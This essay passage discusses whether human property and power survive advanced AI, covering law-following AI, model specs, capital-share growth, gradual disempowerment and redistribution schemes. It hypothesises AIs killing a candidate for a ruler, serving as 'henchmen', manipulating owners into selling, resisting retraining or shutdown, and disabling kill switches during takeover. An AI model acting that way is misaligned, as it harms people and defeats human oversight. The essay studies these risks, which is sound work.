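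In one example, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AIs to kill her opponent. The AIs hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused or revealed the plot, which is one reason rulers have found such crimes risky.

Refusals by ordinary staff have protected property too. After the Bolsheviks took power in November 1917, employees of Russia's State Bank refused for about three weeks to release money to them, and the new government eventually took it by force. AIs trained to follow the law might have refused as the clerks did, while AIs trained to obey anyone with the right password would have released the money to the first person who entered it.

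*Law-Following AI* proposes to treat AIs as "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have rights. AIs would not need to own anything, so the proposal avoids many of the objections to Salib and Goldstein's. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, notes that Spanish law already recognizes entities roughly like this, but doubts that training can make AIs keep obeying the law once people stop watching them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before governments give AIs any power, they should check that the AIs will obey the law even when someone orders them to break it.

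O'Keefe and colleagues would not require an AI to follow every law perfectly, and they would let it take some legal risks. They care most about central parts of constitutional and criminal law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm. Theft and fraud are crimes nearly everywhere, so ordinary property would be well covered.

They expect a market for AI henchmen, because every legal limit on an AI makes it less useful to its user in some way. A company could gain customers by offering a slightly less scrupulous AI. They favour requiring proof that a government AI will obey the law before it is used, since officials are often immune from lawsuits afterwards. They also suggest technical measures to keep henchmen off large computer systems.

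An AI that won't steal may still do nothing to stop another AI from stealing. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids a model from acting on its own "as an enforcer of laws or morality". *On Owning Galaxies* argues that this contradicts the idea that AIs will uphold property. The contradiction isn't complete, because a police force could still order its AIs to protect owners. But if nobody with authority gave that order, an owner robbed by one company's AI could not expect help from another's.

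### When the people in control can change the law

A law-following AI follows the law as it changes, so it protects owners much better against a ruler who breaks the law than against one who can rewrite it.

India's treatment of its princes shows the difference. A law-following AI in charge of their payments might have kept paying despite the president's order of 1970, which the Supreme Court soon struck down. Once parliament had amended the constitution, the same AI would have stopped. AIs working for Georgia might have refused to give away Cherokee land after the US Supreme Court's ruling in 1832, but would probably have helped to remove the Cherokees once the Senate had ratified the treaty of 1835. The Nazi decree that confiscated deported Jews' property was also formally law.

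O'Keefe and colleagues base much of their argument on the legitimacy of democratically passed laws. This gives AIs a reason to disobey a dictator's decree, if their designers have told them to consider how a law was made. The same argument would not have helped the princes, because a democratic vote ended their payments.

Designers could instead make AIs follow the law as it stood on a particular date. Owners would then be much safer, but nobody could raise taxes, break up a monopoly or correct an injustice. Abolition took away what the law treated as property, so a rule that prevented all expropriation would have prevented abolition too. AIs bound to British colonial law as it stood in 1830, for example, would have gone on returning escaped slaves to their owners.

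Anthropic tries to deal with this in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, by having Claude consider whether power is legitimate as well as whether it is lawful. Claude should refuse to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy, even if Anthropic itself asks. It should consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. Claude should support such checks even where the law doesn't require them, and should weigh the rule of law as one of many considerations. An AI with these instructions might refuse to carry out a mass expropriation that a captured parliament had approved.

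OpenAI relies more on its own promises. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, it committed to keeping humanity in control of AI and not letting people use its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. But it put these commitments in an overview written mainly for human readers. In the instructions to the model, OpenAI told it to avoid breaking laws and to follow a chain of command with OpenAI's rules at the top. Under the current version, OpenAI still writes the rules, and developers and users direct the models within them, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports.

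Anthropic's approach also has a deliberate gap. Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. If someone steals the model, or if Anthropic's leadership behaves outrageously, Claude should stop helping. But it still shouldn't deceive or sabotage those in control, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing, and a model that fights overseers it considers illegitimate would be very dangerous if it were wrong.

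So a small group that controlled the computers could respond to a refusal by retraining the model. It could also use a model that Anthropic had never trained on the constitution, since the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The refusal would cause some delay, as the bank clerks' refusal did in 1917. Whether the delay saved anyone's property would depend on whether a court, a rival company or another government could intervene in time.

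## Could human property survive in law and still fail to protect people?

Human owners could keep every title they have and still lose most of their place in the economy. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of all capital, and it grows at 10 per cent a year. AIs, or companies that no human controls, own the rest, which grows at 20 per cent. After $t$ years the human share is

$$s_t=\frac{90\times1.1^t}{90\times1.1^t+10\times1.2^t}.$$

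The human share of all wealth falls to about half after 25 years and a tenth after 50, without any theft. Over those 50 years, human wealth grows 117-fold while total wealth grows 1,016-fold.

A 117-fold gain is plenty for buying manufactured goods. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies.

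For energy and other scarce things, the human share of all wealth matters more. Take a household that spends 5 per cent of its income on energy. If its income grows as fast as human wealth and the price of energy grows as fast as all wealth, the same amount of energy will take 43 per cent of its income after 50 years. After about 60 years, it will cost more than the household earns.

That assumes the energy supply doesn't grow, which is pessimistic because AIs would presumably build many power stations. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income, with little sign of a rise. They expect that share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but that may take a long time. Owners of scarce things would also gain. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander suggests that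 land on Earth could become enormously valuable because nobody can make more of it. A family that wanted to stay on its land would have to keep refusing larger offers and pay any property tax on the new value.

Shares also matter for political influence and armed force. A group that is 117 times as rich can still lose an election campaign or a war to one that is thousands of times as rich.

### Why human capital might grow more slowly

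Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* gives several reasons to expect a gap in growth rates, even in a slow and peaceful takeoff. The most profitable capital may be a kind that today's owners don't have, as factories were for owners of farmland. Next time it could be AI minds, computing power or something nobody has thought of yet. Owners would have to sell assets they understand, at some cost, and buy ones they understand badly.

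It is hard to guard against this by buying a little of everything, because index funds mostly hold companies that are already large, while much of the growth in a technological revolution goes to new ones. Millidge notes that even today nobody can buy a stake in every Silicon Valley start-up. A pension fund can invest in a venture capital fund that owns some of them, but middlemen take part of the return at each step. The best new firms may also need little outside money. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of profits.

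Owners also find it hard to charge newcomers the full value of what the owners provide. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly everything the tenant didn't need to live on. But he didn't know what a site was worth to a factory builder. If it was worth 1,000 a year and he guessed 100, the builder kept 900 and could invest it. AIs would probably understand their own projects much better than human investors would, and could build up capital in the same way.

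Millidge argues that the old owners' share shrinks geometrically if they miss even a small part of the value from growth. If they capture a fraction $c$ of the value in each round of growth, they have $c^n$ of the total after $n$ rounds. At 99 per cent, they have about half after 69 rounds. At 50 per cent, which he thinks is probably higher than the actual rate in today's economy, they have about 3 per cent after five.

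The formula is right that the owners' share shrinks, but it exaggerates how fast, because it treats the wealth from earlier rounds as negligible. If each round only doubled total wealth, and owners' share of the new wealth was half their share of the existing wealth, they would keep three quarters of their share each round, or 24 per cent of it after five rounds.

The leak also reduces the human share only if the new owners aren't human. AIs can't own property yet, so for now new fortunes go to other people. But AIs could run the companies. Millidge points out that managers already know far more about a business than its shareholders, who often hold small stakes in hundreds of firms. A company with AI managers could lawfully reinvest all its profits and never pay a dividend, and its human owners might be unable to judge whether that was sensible.

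### Could loyal AIs close the gap?

Most of these disadvantages come from knowing less than AIs do, so they would shrink if owners had equally capable AIs working for them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a world where humans control 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. Drawing on work by Jessica Taylor, he imagines humans dividing into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which would leave humans with 99 per cent of the total influence.

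The assumption in his title is that humans can copy any strategy the AI might use. If it held in the example above, humans' capital would also grow at 20 per cent and their share would stay at 90 per cent. Readers who raised this point against Millidge compared it to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own share of the industrialists, who worked loyally to enrich them.

People who live on their property can't copy every strategy, though, because they have to spend some of the income. If humans earned 20 per cent a year and spent a quarter of it, their capital would grow at 15 per cent, and their share would still fall to about half after 50 years. Humans also need food, clean air and freedom from epidemics, and an AI that needed none of these could threaten them without facing the same threat. If making an AI loyal also made it slower or less capable, part of the original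 gap would remain.

Good investment advice doesn't help owners if someone persuades them to give their property away. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, raises this problem in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything people can. Kulveit compares adults dealing with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old dealing with her parents, who can usually change what she wants, often just by explaining the consequences. AIs might similarly talk owners into selling, and every sale would be legal.

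The law protects children by restricting what adults may do to them, and Kulveit suggests that adults might come to need something similar. A ban on selling land would have helped many Native Americans who lost their plots after the Dawes Act. But such a ban would also stop owners from moving their money into whatever new form of capital was growing fastest.

### Which humans would own the capital?

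Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the case for humans' economic disempowerment unconvincing as it stands, because some people would still receive a large income from capital. He adds that they would be a small fraction of humanity, so most people could not rely on such income.

Trammell and Patel explain why the income would be so concentrated. At present, people who accumulate capital soon run short of workers to use it. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so each extra hammer earns less while each pair of hands earns more. This has kept the share of income going to capital between about 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries. Once robots can do all the work, extra robots stay useful however many there are, and nearly all income goes to their owners.

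The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) also concludes that labour's share of income would approach zero as computing power expanded. Wages would approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, so they would not necessarily be low. But Kulveit warns that if AIs replaced people in general as cheaply as they now replace writers of dull advertising copy, wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At the American federal minimum of $7.25, that is less than a tenth of a cent an hour. Another economist, Albrecht (2026), questions both the prediction that labour's share will vanish and the tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*

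If nearly all income does go to capital, today's distribution of shares becomes very important. Trammell and Patel give these figures for American households' holdings of publicly traded shares in 2023. The last column, worked out from them, compares each group's average holding with an equal split:

| Households, by wealth | Portion of all shares | Average holding, if an equal split is 1 |
|---|---|---|
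| Top 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | 0.02 |

If all income came from shares held in these proportions, the economy would have to grow fiftyfold before the average household in the bottom half received what the average American household receives now. Even then, many would get nothing, since 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

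Economists summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel think the figure for income might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

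They expect inequality to keep rising from there, because the rich save more and can get into better investments. Small investors mostly can't buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. Today a founder without inherited money can still overtake old fortunes. That would end once investors owned AIs that did the entrepreneurs' work, and a family that spent its inheritance could never earn it back.

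Owning a house would probably not protect people much. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house produces nothing that an AI economy needs. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. So most of a house's value lies in the building, which wears out, or in being close to other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less. The owner would still have somewhere to live, but might not be able to sell the house for enough to pay for anything else.

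### People who own nothing

Secure property rights do nothing for someone without property. If wages fell below what it costs to live, that person would depend on gifts or government payments.

There would be enough money to support everyone. If income grew as fast as total wealth does in the opening example, and the population stayed the same, after 50 years a 0.1 per cent tax would pay everyone today's average income. Mowshowitz also expects a very small tax to be enough, but he argues in *Dos Capital* that once the recipients have no leverage, such payments are charity, even when they come from a government.

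Governments might also struggle to tax capital, because its owners could move it abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor then puts all new money into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in less than a year at 100 per cent. Factories that need no workers could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space.

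Trammell and Patel argue that a democracy would find redistribution easier after automation, since it would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax great fortunes heavily. He argues that many tolerate billionaires today because capitalism drives growth, and that they might be less generous towards immortal plutocrats who did nothing. Both arguments hold only if votes still decide what governments do.

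### Would governments still need their citizens?

Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the essay Alexander was answering, warns that AI which replaces labour would give powerful people less reason to care about everyone else.

In 2025 Kulveit and several co-authors developed this concern into an argument about "gradual disempowerment". In their account, companies and ministries replace people one job at a time because machines do the work better or more cheaply, and each replacement makes the state depend a little less on its population. This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit lists what else has kept states under human control: officials have human minds, soldiers and police are human, people can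 revolt, and there are elections. He expects the state's dependence on humans to fall in all these areas at about the same time as labour's share of income.

The army may be the most important of these. The tsar fell in March 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds he had ordered them to suppress, which obedient robots would not have done.

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can live on oil money and need little tax from their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free schooling and health care and many have government jobs. The Gulf monarchies have shared a lot of money with their citizens while giving them very little power. But they shared it partly because they feared revolt.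 When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new spending. A ruler with a robot army would have less reason to share, because revolt would be less of a threat.

Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has shared both money and power. But its government still depends on human workers, officials and soldiers, so we can't infer from its success what would happen if it no longer needed them. A commenter on Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* claims that groups that lost all economic power but kept political power are rare or nonexistent.

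One reply is that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to the old, the disabled and the destitute, and that these payments need not stop (Trammell and Ho, 2026, *Controlling the capital after AGI*). Taxpayers enforce the system on one another. If one rich person cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him contribute, and each of them expects the same treatment.

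This account of how transfers could last is reasonable, but it works only if the payers want the arrangement. Workers who pay for pensions mostly expect to draw one, while a person who owned a thousand robot factories would hardly expect to need a basic income. Trammell and Ho concede that if payments depended only on an understanding among the rich, a shock or a new deal between them could end the payments. Taxes would face the same risk if the rich also controlled the government.

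Trammell and Patel's other reply, that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to do damage, seems weaker. Kulveit answers that biological weapons mainly threaten humans, so they would threaten a state less as it relied more on machines. If the threat did work, a self-interested state would have a strong reason to keep fewer people or control them tightly.

### Shared ownership

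Giving people capital is one answer to Alex Imas's worry about living on a government cheque. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens, from least to most. Each still needs somebody to go on enforcing it:

| Proposal | What people get | What has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | The government taxes owners and pays everyone |
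| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from capital the state owns | Companies honour the state's shares, and the state passes on the income |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Companies and courts honour each person's shares |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and a device that can shut down some equipment | The device works, and its owner is free to use it |

Alaska shows how a fund can survive while the payments from it shrink. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could set the amount each year, regardless of the statutory formula. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, but the formula would have given more than $3,000. Alaskans couldn't make their government pay the full amount, even though they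 elect it.

Individual shares avoid that problem, but people can sell them. From 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher they could exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs for a few dollars. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling as a possible remedy.

Workers have power because they can strike, and kill switches are meant to give people who can switch off machines something like that power. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that giving people ways to destroy critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They use it mainly to show how far control over capital could go. Under AI dominance, AIs might disable the switches or threaten anyone who tried to use one. The switches would be more useful before then, against a government or company that still needed the machines and couldn't easily bypass the machines' owners.

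Other proposals try to keep people from losing power. The essay series *Intelligence Curse* recommends building AI that makes human workers more capable, then giving each person AIs that answer to them, while making institutions more democratic. This might preserve some bargaining power for a while. But if companies and states had much more computing power than individuals, their AIs would probably be far more capable than personal AIs.

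*Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to. Acting early makes sense because people can still strike, vote and refuse orders. A fund set up now could also grow very large. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is already worth about $2 trillion. It invests entirely abroad, mostly in company shares, so its value depends on foreign companies and courts that Norwegian voters don't control.
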